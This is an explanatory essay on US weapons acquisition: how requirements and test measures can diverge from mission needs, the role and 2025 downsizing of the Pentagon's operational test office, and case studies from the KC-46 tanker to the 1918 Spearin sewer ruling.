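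Suppose, for example, that there are ten types of threat radar, nine old and one modern, and the receiver must detect at least 80 percent of signals on average across the types.

| | Receiver A | Receiver B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine older radars | 90% | 83% |
| The modern radar | 0% | 50% |
| Average over the ten types | 81% | 79.7% |
| Result against the 80% requirement | Passes | Fails |
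| Detected if 6 in 10 radars met at sea are modern | 36% | 63% |

The requirement gives each type of radar the same weight, but a submarine doesn't meet them equally often. If the enemy has put the modern radar on most of its patrol planes, receiver A misses nearly two-thirds of the signals. The submarine's captain may also take the silence to mean that it is safe to keep the mast up. Yet a contractor who improved the receiver from A to B would go from meeting the requirement to failing it.

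DOT&E concluded that an upgrade tested in October 2012 made the real receiver better at intercepting low-probability-of-intercept radars, which are designed to be hard to detect. But after testing the next version in August 2016, DOT&E still called the receiver "limited in operational effectiveness for some threat radars", based on the earlier results.

Averages can mislead even when the test is thorough. DOT&E described a system tested against various threats in different ocean and daylight conditions. The overall average suggested that the system was meeting its requirements, but a fuller analysis showed that it was failing significantly under one set of conditions, so its developers knew what to fix.

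An average can also hide a strength. In World War II, American aircraft carried a magnetic detector that could find submerged submarines, but only within about 100 yards, and its search rate was at best a fiftieth of radar's. Thousands of hours of flights with it over the North Atlantic produced nothing. Then the Navy used it across the Strait of Gibraltar, where German submarines were passing through underwater and radar couldn't detect them. It led to two sinkings in the first two months, and Morse and Kimball report that the Germans then stopped trying to pass for more than six months.

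### Why programs measure the machine anyway

Measures of performance remain popular because they are available early. The rescue service can time a search flight in an afternoon. To show that the drone had raised the share of walkers found alive from 40 percent to 60 percent, the service would need about 50 searches, even if it knew the old figure exactly. At 12 searches a year, that would take about four years, which is longer than the manufacturer would want to wait for payment.

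They also make it clear who is responsible. The drone's maker controls about 20 minutes of the 140-minute rescue. If a walker dies because the volunteers' car got stuck in the snow, the maker isn't at fault, so no sensible company would sign a contract guaranteeing that walkers survive. It can guarantee that the drone will search 2 square kilometers in 40 minutes.

The choice of measure also affects how much testing is needed. A mission result is often a yes or a no, and estimating a probability from such results takes many trials. DOT&E estimated that measuring a weapon's median miss distance takes about a third as many tests as measuring its probability of a hit. The threshold a requirement sets can matter even more than the measure it uses. A 99 percent chance of completing a 6-hour mission without a failure means about 600 hours between failures, which takes at least 1,800 hours of testing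 to verify. A 95 percent chance means 120 hours between failures, which takes 360 hours of testing.

These are good reasons to use measures of performance in contracts, but they don't justify key parameters that have no connection to the mission. A threshold can be cheap to test, available early and fair to the contractor and still rest on a faulty model, as the Gray Eagle's reliability figure may have done. *How the Choice of Measures of Effectiveness Constrains Operational Analysis*, which draws mostly on the analyst's own mistakes, concludes that people more often spend too little effort on choosing measures than too much. Hitch had earlier made much the same complaint at RAND.

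### Connecting the two

The Pentagon's requirements manual, as DOT&E quoted it in 2012, defines operational effectiveness as a system's overall ability to accomplish a mission when representative personnel use it in the expected environment. In operational testing, ordinary users try the system under realistic conditions, and checking the thresholds is only a secondary purpose. DOT&E thought a key parameter should ideally measure mission accomplishment, lend itself to a good test and capture the reason for buying the system. For the ground vehicle, testers suggested measuring whether a unit could reach its geographic objectives while keeping its losses low. DOT&E also planned to require every master test plan to include the users' rationale for each requirement, so that someone can judge whether a system that falls short is still good enough.

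The next year, DOT&E took the P-8A case to the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who leads the council that approves major requirements. In 2013, DOT&E issued two guidance memos on testing. The memos required test measures to reflect mission accomplishment instead of the technical performance of one subsystem, and to be continuous quantities, such as time or distance, wherever possible. Tests also had to cover the conditions in which people would actually use a system, including those its requirements left out, and could no longer rely on single averages.

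The wider tests cost money, and some officials believed that testers were adding requirements and delays to programs. A Pentagon review found no significant evidence that they typically did. DOT&E, which quoted this finding, had an interest in it.

Where the parameters are poor, testers can also compare a new system with the one it replaces. DOT&E (2014) judged the Virginia-class submarine effective because it performed at least as well as the older Los Angeles class and was harder to detect. This comparison needs no new threshold, but it works only if the old system was good enough.

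A minimum operational sweep rate against submerged submarines would have been a natural key parameter for the P-8A. It is continuous, and it reflects the performance of the crew and sensors as well as the aircraft. But it varies with the water and the target, so the Navy would have needed separate values for several conditions, and a fair test would have needed real submarines.

In 2014, DOT&E wrote that the P-8A could not carry out its full range of antisubmarine tasks until the Navy integrated a capable sensor for searching broad areas. By 2020 the aircraft had one, and DOT&E found it effective in some environments, though it did not meet the program's requirements in all of them.

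## Verification, validation and the gap between them

The P-8A did well in verification, which checked its range and load against the Navy's requirements, but badly in validation, when crews went out to hunt submarines with it.

### Two questions and several definitions

The software engineer Barry Boehm summed up the difference in two questions that engineers still quote: "Am I building the product right?" for verification, and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. NASA uses nearly the same words in its software guidance, where verification ensures that the "product is built right" and validation ensures that the "right product is built".

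The formal definitions are less consistent. NASA's software rules contain four definitions of validation, taken from different documents. One covers solving the right problem and meeting user needs. Another is evaluating a system to determine whether it satisfies specified requirements, which most engineers would call verification. SEBoK's definitions also conflict. According to its *Validation (glossary)*, verification confirms that a system satisfies its system requirements. But in SEBoK's *System Validation*, Faisandier and Adcock treat verification as comparing the product with its design, and validation as comparing it with the system requirements and stakeholder requirements.

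The difference can matter in a contract. Suppose the manufacturer's own pilot flies the rescue drone over a flat meadow in June and searches 2 square kilometers in 38 minutes. The flight verifies a requirement under the glossary's definition, but it counts toward validation under Faisandier and Adcock's comparison, so the manufacturer could report progress on validation before any rescuer had used the drone. A buyer who wants evidence that the drone finds walkers should write down who will fly it, where, and what counts as success, because the word "validated" doesn't specify any of these.

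Engineers also use the terms verification and validation for checks on a requirement itself. Verifying a requirement means checking its form, according to SEBoK's *System Verification*, while validating it means checking it against what the stakeholders expect. The drone camera's 10 °C requirement would have passed verification but failed validation.

### Four ways to verify

Engineers verify a product by inspection, analysis, demonstration or test.

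| Method | What the engineer does | Drone requirement it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Looks at or measures the product without running it | Mass of no more than 12 kg in its case |
| Analysis | Calculates or simulates the result from other data | Each motor completes 399 searches in 400 |
| Demonstration | Runs the product and watches whether it works | Tablet responds to gloved fingers |
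| Test | Runs the product in controlled conditions and measures it | Battery delivers 420 Wh at −15 °C |

The choice of verification method depends on the requirement. According to IEEE's *System Verification And Validation*, engineers often verify structural requirements by inspection, while dynamic performance calls for test or analysis. Cost matters too, since 920 motor trials would be too expensive for a small rescue service. The manufacturer was wrong to verify the battery's cold-weather requirement by inspecting suppliers' certificates, because that requirement needed a test.

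Engineers can use all four verification methods on the parts and still miss an error in the connection between them. NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter this way in September 1999. The interface specification correctly required the contractor's ground software to report thruster firings in newton-seconds, but the software reported them in pound-force seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor. The spacecraft came within about 57 kilometers of the surface of Mars instead of the planned 226, too low to survive. NASA's investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software end to end against the specification. Checking one line of its output against a hand calculation would have exposed the error.

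### Validating before there is a product

Validation can start long before the system is built. Engineers can take users through the operating concept and ask which requirement makes each step possible. NASA recommends building prototypes, so that customers can see a requirement in action and change it, and doing quick spreadsheet analyses before anyone writes code. In user trials, the people who will use the product try an early version. Operational testing comes last and usually costs the most, because it needs a nearly finished system. Faisandier and Adcock advise against treating any result as definitive until the whole system runs in its real environment, since a system that passes in one environment may fail in another.

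Validating the requirements before design is far cheaper than validating the finished product. The program office could have checked the 10 °C figure in one evening by renting a heat-sensing camera and filming a volunteer in a padded jacket from a nearby slope while he lay on a mat in the snow for an hour. If the office found only after delivery that the figure was wrong, it would need a more sensitive camera and perhaps a larger battery, and each change would reopen a supplier's contract.

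Teams often skip early validation of requirements, even though it costs little. Faisandier and Adcock list two common mistakes: waiting until the system is complete, and relying only on testing, which can't start until there is something to test. Incentives probably matter as much. A program office gets credit for getting a specification signed on time, but not for discovering that it is wrong. Users are busy, and a rescuer who reads a hundred "shall" statements may struggle to picture using the system on a hillside at night. If the office cuts validation to save money, the consequences may not appear for years. NASA's guidance suggests that validating Mars Polar Lander's software requirements against the expected landing conditions might have exposed the omission.

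Early validation can't find every problem, because some appear only when real users operate the real product. The US military therefore tests for these in a separate stage.

### An independent test office

The Pentagon divides most of its testing into developmental and operational testing. In developmental testing, contractors and government laboratories check the design's progress, largely against the specification. In operational testing, ordinary troops use production-quality equipment, and each military service has its own agency to run the tests.

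Before the 1970s the military services conducted operational tests with little supervision. According to the National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998), testers were often subordinate to the organizations developing the weapons. In 1971 Congress required the Defense Department to report operational test results, and the department told the services to assign the testing to commands independent of the developers. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who advises the Secretary of Defense and also reports to Congress.

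By law, a major program can't go beyond low-rate production, a small first run, until it has completed initial operational testing. The director then reports whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. A weapon is suitable if troops can keep it in service, which depends on qualities such as reliability and safety.

Congress wanted an independent office because the people running a program have reasons to play down its faults. The National Research Council describes program managers who earn promotion by reaching the next milestone and who may hold back bad news that could delay or end the program. Programs in serious trouble may also have the least money for testing, because development has used it up. What counts as a failure is also open to negotiation in a "scoring conference", where six to eight people, some of them representing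 the program manager, decide which test events to count.

DOT&E wasn't effective at first. In 1987 government auditors found that many of its supposedly independent reports repeated the services' documents word for word. DOT&E officials agreed and said the main problem was a staff shortage.

### What operational tests find late

In 2010 Congress worried that operational tests were exposing problems that developmental tests should have found, so DOT&E began counting such cases. *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, a chapter in DOT&E's fiscal 2013 annual report, covers 44 programs with significant problems. In 12, the problems appeared only in operational testing, and DOT&E thought developmental testing should have caught them. Another 10 had already seen their problems in developmental testing but went ahead to operational testing, where the problems reappeared. Six postponed their operational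 test to make repairs. The remaining 16 had found their problems early and still had time to fix them.

DOT&E's main explanation was that developmental tests often check narrow requirements in gentle conditions. For example, every unit of one air-launched radar jammer met its navigation requirement in developmental testing, but several had unexpected navigation errors on a more realistic range. Operational testers found more than 400 cybersecurity weaknesses in 33 programs over two years, about 90 percent of which could have been found earlier.

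In fiscal 2014, 48 programs went through operational testing. DOT&E found at least one significant problem in 33 of them and none in the other 15. The 33 programs had 69 significant problems, not counting cybersecurity.

| When the problem could have been found | Effectiveness | Suitability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program already knew about it | 19 | 23 | 42 |
| New, but earlier tests could have found it | 10 | 6 | 16 |
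| New, and only an operational test could find it | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 32 | 69 |

Only 11 of the 69 problems (16 percent) required an operational test to find. Better developmental testing might have caught another 16 problems. Programs already knew about the other 42, so more testing would have revealed nothing new about them except, perhaps, how much they mattered in use. Nine programs entered their initial or follow-on operational tests with known effectiveness problems, and five of them had not identified a fix. A large part of the gap between specification and need was therefore a management problem.

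The numbers have weaknesses. They come from a single year. DOT&E decided with hindsight which problems earlier tests could have found, and it counted only those serious enough to lower its own ratings.

### Do the testers cause the delays?

Developers were already complaining in 1997 of delays and expense caused by "what they perceive as overzealous testers", according to a government report quoted by the National Research Council.

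DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) examined 115 programs that had slipped by at least six months and found that 87 had performance problems that came to light in testing. Only developmental tests revealed these problems in 38 programs, only operational tests in 17, and both in 32. Trouble running the tests, such as a shortage of targets or ships, contributed to 26 delays, but each of those programs also had at least one other cause of delay. DOT&E concluded that the faults found in testing, rather than the testing itself, usually delay programs.

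The distinction is fair, but the count can't show how much each cause mattered, because most of the programs had several. Funding, scheduling or management problems affected 72 programs, and manufacturing, software or integration problems affected 61. A program that lost three years to a funding dispute and two months to a faulty radio would count once under each. The briefing also comes from the office whose reputation was at stake.

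A second complaint is that testers judge weapons on things the contract doesn't require. Suppose the Army orders a radio for the desert and the testers take it into a jungle, where it fails. The contractor has delivered what it promised and the program manager has managed what he was given, but the program could lose its funding over a bad report. To fix the radio, the government would have to change the contract and pay for the extra work. Meanwhile, soldiers would be using the old radio, which might be worse in both places.

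In 2013, DOT&E defended its guidance calling for tests in such conditions, arguing that an operational test is usually the only way to learn how a weapon performs there and that testing costs a small fraction of what a program costs. The argument is strong because a contract and an operational test serve different purposes. The contract determines what the contractor owes, while the test helps the Pentagon decide whether to buy more and tells troops what the weapon can't do. If the contract has no jungle requirement, the contractor has a good defense when the weapon fails in a jungle, but the Pentagon still needs to know how it performs there. The missing requirement is a better reason to have testers read the requirements before anyone signs them than to skip the test.

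Operational testers sometimes impose large costs on programs, but a review requested by Congress found few cases. For *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), GAO asked the military services which of the 454 programs that DOT&E oversaw from 2010 to 2014 had been in significant disputes with it. The services named 42, fewer than 10 percent, although they had good reason to name every case they could. GAO studied 10 of the most serious disputes and found that DOT&E's concerns were valid in all 10. Service officials still thought that some of the testing was unnecessary and took too little account of limited test resources. Three of the 10 disputes had considerable effects on cost or schedule, and settling two of them added hundreds of millions of dollars.

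### The 2025 cut

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support within seven days. He wrote in the order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

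The argument behind the cut is about risk. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes Hegseth's November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A weapon can't protect anyone until it arrives, so a faster program with a few undetected faults might save more lives than a slower one with none. That could be true for some weapons, but someone has to know how serious the faults are, and DOT&E was the office that reported them.

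Sources differ on the office's size before the cut. Military Times gives 126 authorized civilian positions, while the positions in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. By either count, the office was still down by about half its civilian positions or more in January 2026.

The number of programs that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. The cut doesn't explain all of the drop, since some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs to cover, some in fields they didn't know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months, because the contractor whose work had stopped managed the data.

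The services can field weapons without many of the usual steps under a streamlined procedure called the middle tier of acquisition. DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programs in February 2026, and some of its staff feared that the services would use the procedure to avoid operational testing.

GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case of this. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance, because with fewer people looking for faults, more would go unrecorded, and the first evidence might come from troops using the weapon.

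The office's own results don't settle the question either. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), 4 of the 11 systems that it could rate for effectiveness were effective (36 percent), compared with 89 of 167 (53 percent) over the previous nine years. If each of the 11 had a 53 percent chance of being rated effective, four or fewer would be about one time in five, so the drop could easily be due to chance. DOT&E judged the testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, about the same share as before. But the fiscal year ended on September 30, 2025, only four months after the order, and the services had probably planned most of those tests well before the order.

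Congress has pushed back with a fiscal 2026 defense law that requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its statutory work. Another directive required DOT&E to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected its testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026.

By July 31, 2026, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The missing reports include the fiscal 2013 and 2014 editions, which contain the counts of problems found late. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported at the end of August that the Pentagon was still defending the cuts as a way to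 save money.

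## Programs that met the specification and failed the need

The annual reports that DOT&E removed from its website describe many weapons that met their written requirements but did not meet their users' needs. DOT&E's 2014 briefing *The Value of Operational Testing and Evaluation* collects some of these cases, and government auditors have documented another, the Air Force's newest tanker. The table lists five cases.

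| System | What people needed | Requirement as written | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army infantry sensors | Warning of enemy activity | Pictures in which a face is recognizable at set distances | An enemy who looks for the sensors |
| Combat helmet | Protection from fragments and certain bullets | The bullet does not go through | How far the shell bends inward |
| Navy minehunting drone | Mines found quickly and accurately | An average of 75 hours between serious failures | The sonar |
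| Antisubmarine rocket | Submarines sunk from a distance | The torpedo lands close to the aim point | Finding the submarine |
| Tanker refueling boom | Fuel for many types of aircraft in flight | A set force to compress the boom | Whether light aircraft can push that hard |

### An enemy who looks back

The infantry sensors were meant to send pictures to a unit's operations center. The key parameters for some of them did not include a detection range or a probability of detection, so a camera that sent one clear picture of a person a week could have passed.

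The sensors met these requirements. In the summer of 2010, the Army tested them at White Sands Missile Range, with soldiers playing a capable enemy, as DOT&E had urged. Those soldiers easily spotted the large antennas that transmitted the pictures. They also fooled the sensors, so most of the pictures were false alarms. The soldiers using the sensors said they had several other ways to do the same job and preferred them. The Army decided the sensors were unnecessary and canceled that part of the program.

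A better requirement could have prevented the antenna problem. If the engineers had been required to hide each sensor from a patrol 50 meters away, they would have noticed the problem before building the sensor. But the Army could have learned that soldiers already had something they liked more only by asking them, not by writing a better sensor requirement.

A requirement can also understate the enemy's weapons. The program office for the MRAP, a family of armored trucks for Iraq and Afghanistan, planned to test the trucks only against the bomb sizes in the key parameters. Troops were already facing bigger bombs, so DOT&E insisted on testing with bigger charges. The tests exposed serious weaknesses and large differences in protection between models, and the program office developed design changes that mechanics could make to trucks already in the field.

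### A bullet that stops too late

The Enhanced Combat Helmet began with an urgent request in 2009. Marines wanted a helmet that would stop high-energy fragments and certain small-arms bullets but otherwise match the ones they already wore. The manufacturer, Ceradyne, used polyethylene fibers, which stop a bullet by stretching. The stretching makes the shell harder to penetrate but also lets it bend further toward the skull.

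The helmet had a limit on bending for one threat and exceeded it in its first acceptance tests, DOT&E reported in fiscal 2011. The problem occurred with 9-millimeter shots, according to *ECH Program Manager Explains Test Problems* (2011). The Marine Corps found that the helmet's position on the clay-filled test head strongly affected the measurements. It tightened the procedure, and the helmet passed a second round of tests.

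The requirement for the small-arms bullet that the Marines most wanted to stop covered only penetration. DOT&E concluded in fiscal 2012 that the helmet met all its ballistic requirements but was unlikely to give meaningful protection over much of that bullet's effective range. Bullets that did not penetrate still bent the shell further than the accepted 9-millimeter standard allows, and the Armed Forces Medical Examiner's Office warned that such a blow could be lethal.

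The Marine Corps approved full-rate production in 2012. When Ceradyne brought in new machinery to make more helmets, bullets began to go through them. The company changed the material, and the helmet passed a third set of tests in 2013. DOT&E repeated its warning about bending, but production went ahead.

The helmet is the least clear-cut of the five cases. Doctors have no definitive way to relate dent depth to injury, so any limit for the stronger bullet would have been partly a guess. The helmet also stopped fragments better than the older ones, which was half of what the Marines had asked for. Still, with a written limit, the Marine Corps would have had to choose openly between waiting for a better material and buying a helmet mainly for fragments.

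### 192.5 hours or 31.3

The Remote Minehunting System was a diesel-powered drone that traveled mostly underwater and towed a sonar. The Navy planned to operate it from the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship. The drone had to average 75 hours between operational mission failures, which are breakdowns serious enough to stop the mission.

In 2013 tests, the drone averaged 192.5 hours between failures under the scoring rules in the program's requirements document and 31.3 hours under operational criteria. The program's rules excluded the sonar, which raised the average because sonar breakdowns didn't count as failures and the hours the drone ran with a broken sonar still counted. Suppose the drone runs for 300 hours and breaks down twice, while its sonar breaks down six times and works for only 200 of those hours. Without the sonar, the average is 300 divided by 2, or 150 hours. With it,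 the average is 200 divided by 8, or 25 hours.

If failures occur at random, a drone that averages 192.5 hours between failures has an 88 percent chance of finishing a 24-hour search at sea without one, compared with 46 percent for a drone that averages 31.3 hours.

Navy officials told Congress in 2013 that tests had shown reliability "substantially exceeding requirements". This was true under the program's own rules if they meant the 192.5-hour figure. In 2015 and 2016, the Pentagon's acquisition office published a third figure, 75.3 hours, just above the requirement. DOT&E called this figure inflated and debunked, and found no statistical evidence that reliability had improved over three versions of the drone. After two senators wrote to express concern, the Navy commissioned an independent review, and in early 2016 it canceled the system. Operational testing of the ship's minehunting equipment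 slipped to fiscal 2020 at the earliest.

The requirement for search speed had a similar gap. It set no limit on false alarms, and it excluded the time spent planning, traveling to and from the search area, studying the sonar pictures and recovering from breakdowns. The ship's own minehunting requirement included all of these, so the drone could meet its requirement while the ship missed its own. An engineer could have seen this by comparing the two definitions, but they were in separate documents. DOT&E called such inconsistencies a recurring problem.

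The program may have left out the sonar because the drone's manufacturer didn't control it, but the Navy then needed a second requirement for the drone and sonar together. The Army's Stryker reconnaissance vehicle, which detects nuclear, biological and chemical hazards, had a reliability requirement as narrow as the minehunter's, excluding its sensors and mission equipment. DOT&E judged the vehicle unsuitable because the complete system kept failing, and the Pentagon ordered improvements before the Army could field it. The program accepted the wider measure, the manufacturer made both the vehicle and the sensors more reliable, and the vehicle passed a later evaluation.

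### One step of three

To attack a distant submarine with the Vertical Launch Antisubmarine Rocket, a ship's sonar must locate the submarine, the rocket must carry a torpedo there, and the torpedo must find its target. When the Navy updated the rocket to carry a newer torpedo, the Mk 54, the key parameters for the updated rocket covered only the second step. They set its minimum and maximum range and how close to the aim point the torpedo had to enter the water, regardless of where the submarine was.

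DOT&E evaluated the whole sequence in January 2010 and found that ships' sonars could not locate a submarine accurately enough to put the torpedo within reasonable reach of it. Incomplete tests of the torpedo also raised doubts. DOT&E concluded that the rocket did not give ships an effective way to attack submarines from a distance.

If the sonar's typical error is 2,000 yards and the rocket's is 300, the combined error is about 2,022 yards by the square-root rule for independent errors. A perfect rocket would reduce that total by only 22 yards. The Navy could have kept tightening the rocket's accuracy requirement for years with almost no improvement in its chances of hitting a submarine.

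DOT&E did not observe a complete attack because safety rules forbade firing at a crewed submarine, and the substitute targets did not sound or evade like one. The office instead combined results from earlier sonar tests with results from the torpedo's tests. This is weaker evidence than a full trial, but a failure at any one step is enough to make the attack fail.

The rocket's own program office probably could not have solved this, since improving a ship's sonar was not its job. The Navy had already found a better approach for defense against cruise missiles. In 1996 it required each new class of ship to have a stated probability of defeating a missile raid without being hit. The requirement covers the ship's radar, missiles and software together, although separate program offices develop them. The Navy later combined their tests too, and DOT&E reports that this cut $240 million from an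 estimated $1.1 billion in test costs.

### The tanker's camera and boom

The KC-46 is a Boeing 767 airliner converted to refuel other aircraft in flight. An operator steers a boom, a rigid telescoping tube, into a receptacle on the aircraft behind. On older tankers the operator looks through a window, but on the KC-46 the operator sits near the cockpit and watches camera images on a screen. Both the cameras and the boom had serious defects, which the contract treated very differently.

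The Air Force's 2011 development contract for the KC-46 tanker capped the government's share of the cost at $4.9 billion and required Boeing to correct deficiencies at its own expense. It also required the camera system to provide sufficient visual clarity in all lighting conditions. GAO's *KC-46 Tanker Modernization* (2019) reports that in flight tests, glare washed out the picture or turned it black at some sun angles. Operators also had trouble judging depth, and the boom sometimes struck the receiving aircraft outside the receptacle without their noticing. On a stealth aircraft such as the F-22, this can damage the coating and make the aircraft visible to radar.

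Because the cameras didn't meet the contract, Boeing had to pay for a new system. In April 2020, the U.S. Air Force announced that Boeing would redesign the system and retrofit the fleet at no additional cost to the government (*Air Force, Boeing agree on final KC-46 RVS 2.0 design*). The Air Force had been withholding 20 percent of the payment for each aircraft until Boeing fixed the defects. That month it gave up some of this leverage by releasing $882 million to help the company through the pandemic, according to GAO's *KC-46 Tanker* (2022).

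After a refueling boom connects, the receiving aircraft pushes it partway back in, to the normal refueling position. The KC-46's boom took more force to compress than the booms on older tankers, so pilots of light aircraft had to add power. When the boom disconnected, that extra power could throw the aircraft forward into it. The A-10 attack jet has its receptacle on the nose, so a strike could break the windshield.

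The development contract set no limit on this force. Boeing proposed one, and the Air Force accepted it in August 2016, when it approved the first production run without fully testing the boom. The boom met the agreed limit, so the Air Force had to pay for the fix. In 2019, GAO put the government's share of the cost of correcting the aircraft's defects at more than $300 million.

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force Systems Engineering Processes* (2021) blamed the program office's management. In 2014, the office decided that a reduced set of flight tests would be enough. The boom failed tests in January 2016 and Boeing had to redesign it, but the office kept the reduced plan, which left out the conditions most likely to expose the problem. By October 2020, Boeing had delivered 38 tankers that could not refuel the A-10. The Inspector General thought better management would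 have saved the Air Force the $100 million it had by then committed to another redesign. Someone would still have had to pay for a softer boom, but if the tests had come first, the Air Force could have refused Boeing's figure.

By the usual rules for writing requirements, the boom requirement was better because a tester could check its number, while NASA's checklist warns against words like "sufficient." Yet only the vague camera requirement protected the Air Force. "All lighting conditions" described how crews would use the cameras, so Boeing carried the risk that its design would fall short. The boom requirement replaced the real condition, that an A-10 pilot can push the boom in, with a force that nobody had fully tested. By accepting that number, the Air Force also accepted the risk that it was wrong.

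Vague wording lets a contractor argue that its cameras are sufficient, and it didn't get the KC-46's cameras fixed quickly. The Air Force identified the defects in 2017 and 2018, and in 2022 GAO reported an expected fix in 2024. In May 2026 the Air Force and Boeing announced a new plan, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *KC-46 Plan Vows Readiness Boost but Vision System Slips to 2028* reported the latest delay. An Air Force spokesperson told the magazine that this was a minor adjustment that moved certification by one quarter, but Aviation Week's *KC-46 Recovery Plan Moves Vision System Upgrade To 2028* (2026) counted a delay of more than a year.

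Boeing (2026) announced in June that the new cameras had completed their first phase of flight testing. *KC-46's New Remote Vision System Completes Initial 'Non-Contact' Testing*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the boom did not touch another aircraft during these flights. The retrofit plan cuts the time to refit the fleet from 13 years to 7. Boeing will supply the engineering, parts and training, but Air Force staff will do the installation, which may shift some of the cost back to the government. A replacement actuator to drive the boom's telescoping tube was also still in progress. Air Force leaders have said Boeing must resolve the critical defects before they sign a contract for 75 more tankers.

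In 2019, with both defects still open, program officials expected the KC-46 to meet all 21 of its performance goals, including all nine key performance parameters, so tracking those goals would not have revealed the defects.

### Missing the requirement and serving the need

Requirements can also be too strict, or strict about the wrong thing. The C-5M is an old Air Force C-5 cargo plane with new engines and other improvements. One key parameter required it to be mission-capable, or fit to fly at least one of its missions, 75 percent of the time. When the Air Force tested three of the planes in a 30-day surge that imitated wartime, the rate was 68 percent. During six especially busy days, it was 66 percent. The rate for the older C-5s was 56 percent.

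DOT&E then found that the fleet could carry 5.1 million ton-miles of cargo a day, partly because the new engines let the plane fly longer routes without stopping. Together with the other transport planes, that was enough to meet the Pentagon's calculated need, so DOT&E did not consider the shortfall operationally significant.

In the planned fleet of 52, a 75 percent rate would keep 39 planes ready, a 67 percent rate about 35, and the older planes' rate only 29. But the test covered only three planes for 30 days, or 90 plane-days, so the gap between 68 and 75 percent is about six plane-days. One long repair could account for it, and the true rate could also be lower than the test showed.

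The Virginia-class submarine missed two key parameters in its initial operational test, but DOT&E judged it effective by comparing it with the Los Angeles class. The thresholds are classified, so outsiders can't tell how badly it missed them.

A new system can meet its requirements and still be worse than the one it replaces. When the Navy modernized the Virginia's sonar, it set a lower reliability requirement than the old sonar had. The new sonar met that requirement but was significantly less reliable than the old one.

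DOT&E excused the C-5M and faulted the minehunter after applying the same test to both, which was whether crews could do the job. A program manager could more reasonably call its findings arbitrary where the job is hard to measure, as with the helmet, because the result then depends more on the testers' judgment.

### Why these cases give no rate

DOT&E's 2014 briefing presents 13 examples under the heading that key parameters alone aren't sufficient. Dividing 13 by the 454 programs that the office oversaw from 2010 to 2014 wouldn't give a meaningful failure rate. The office chose its examples to show the value of its own work, so it had no reason to list programs whose requirements served users well. It also didn't claim that the list of failures was complete. Some of the 13, including the C-5M, did better than their requirements suggested.

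The individual cases are better supported than any count of programs that failed this way. The Army canceled its own sensors, the Navy canceled the minehunter after an independent review, and GAO and the Inspector General investigated the tanker. But the tanker is well known because it went wrong, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

Calculating how often programs meet their requirements but fail their users would take four counts: programs that did both, programs that did neither, programs that only met their requirements, and programs that only served their users. The nearest figure in DOT&E's fiscal 2016 report is for reliability requirements. Of 26 systems that had operational tests after approval for production, 11 met those requirements, about 4 failed, another 4 met them only in part, and testers could not assess the remaining 7. These results cover only one kind of requirement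 and don't measure how often meeting it helped users.

An independent researcher could assemble the four counts by comparing each program's key parameters with DOT&E's verdict on that program. This would require the annual reports and, for programs like the Virginia class, a security clearance.

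## Specifying results or methods: the 1994 reform and after

Boeing paid for the KC-46's cameras and the Air Force paid for its boom because of how each requirement was written. Buyers face a similar choice in almost every contract. They can specify how to build a product, in a design (or detail) specification, or what it must do, in a performance specification. In 1994 the US Defense Department told its programs to prefer performance specifications, and people still disagree about the results.

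### A sewer in Brooklyn

Early in the 20th century, a contractor named Spearin agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800. A 6-foot brick sewer crossed the site, so he first had to move a section of it. The Navy's plans fixed the new section's dimensions, material and location. The table compares that requirement with an invented performance version.

| | Design specification | Performance specification |
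|---|---|---|
| Wording | Build a 6-foot brick sewer along the line on the plans | Carry the water from the heaviest rain in 20 years, at high tide, without flooding the site |
| What the supplier may choose | Almost nothing | Size, shape, material and route |
| How the buyer checks it | Tape measure and a look at the bricks | Calculation, or waiting for a storm |
| Who has to understand the drainage | Buyer | Supplier |

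Spearin built the section as specified, and the government accepted it. About a year later, heavy rain coincided with a high tide, and the sewer burst in several places and flooded the excavation. Spearin's sewer joined a 7-foot sewer elsewhere in the yard. A dam at least 5 feet high in that sewer had forced most of the water into his. Neither the city's plans nor the Navy's showed the dam. The specification relied on a false assumption about the environment, that the 7-foot sewer was open.

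Repairs would have cost $3,875. Spearin refused to continue unless the government took responsibility for the sewers. After 15 months of investigation and letters, the Navy annulled his contract, and he sued. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), Justice Brandeis wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that a contractor who agrees to do something possible for a fixed price gets no extra money when it proves harder than expected. But a contractor who has to follow the owner's plans isn't responsible for defects in those plans. By prescribing the sewer, the government had implicitly promised that it would be adequate.

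The contract required Spearin to examine the site and check the plans, but the Court held that this didn't oblige him to judge whether the plans would achieve their purpose. The government had to pay him $141,180.86, which covered his unreimbursed spending and the $60,000 profit he would have made.

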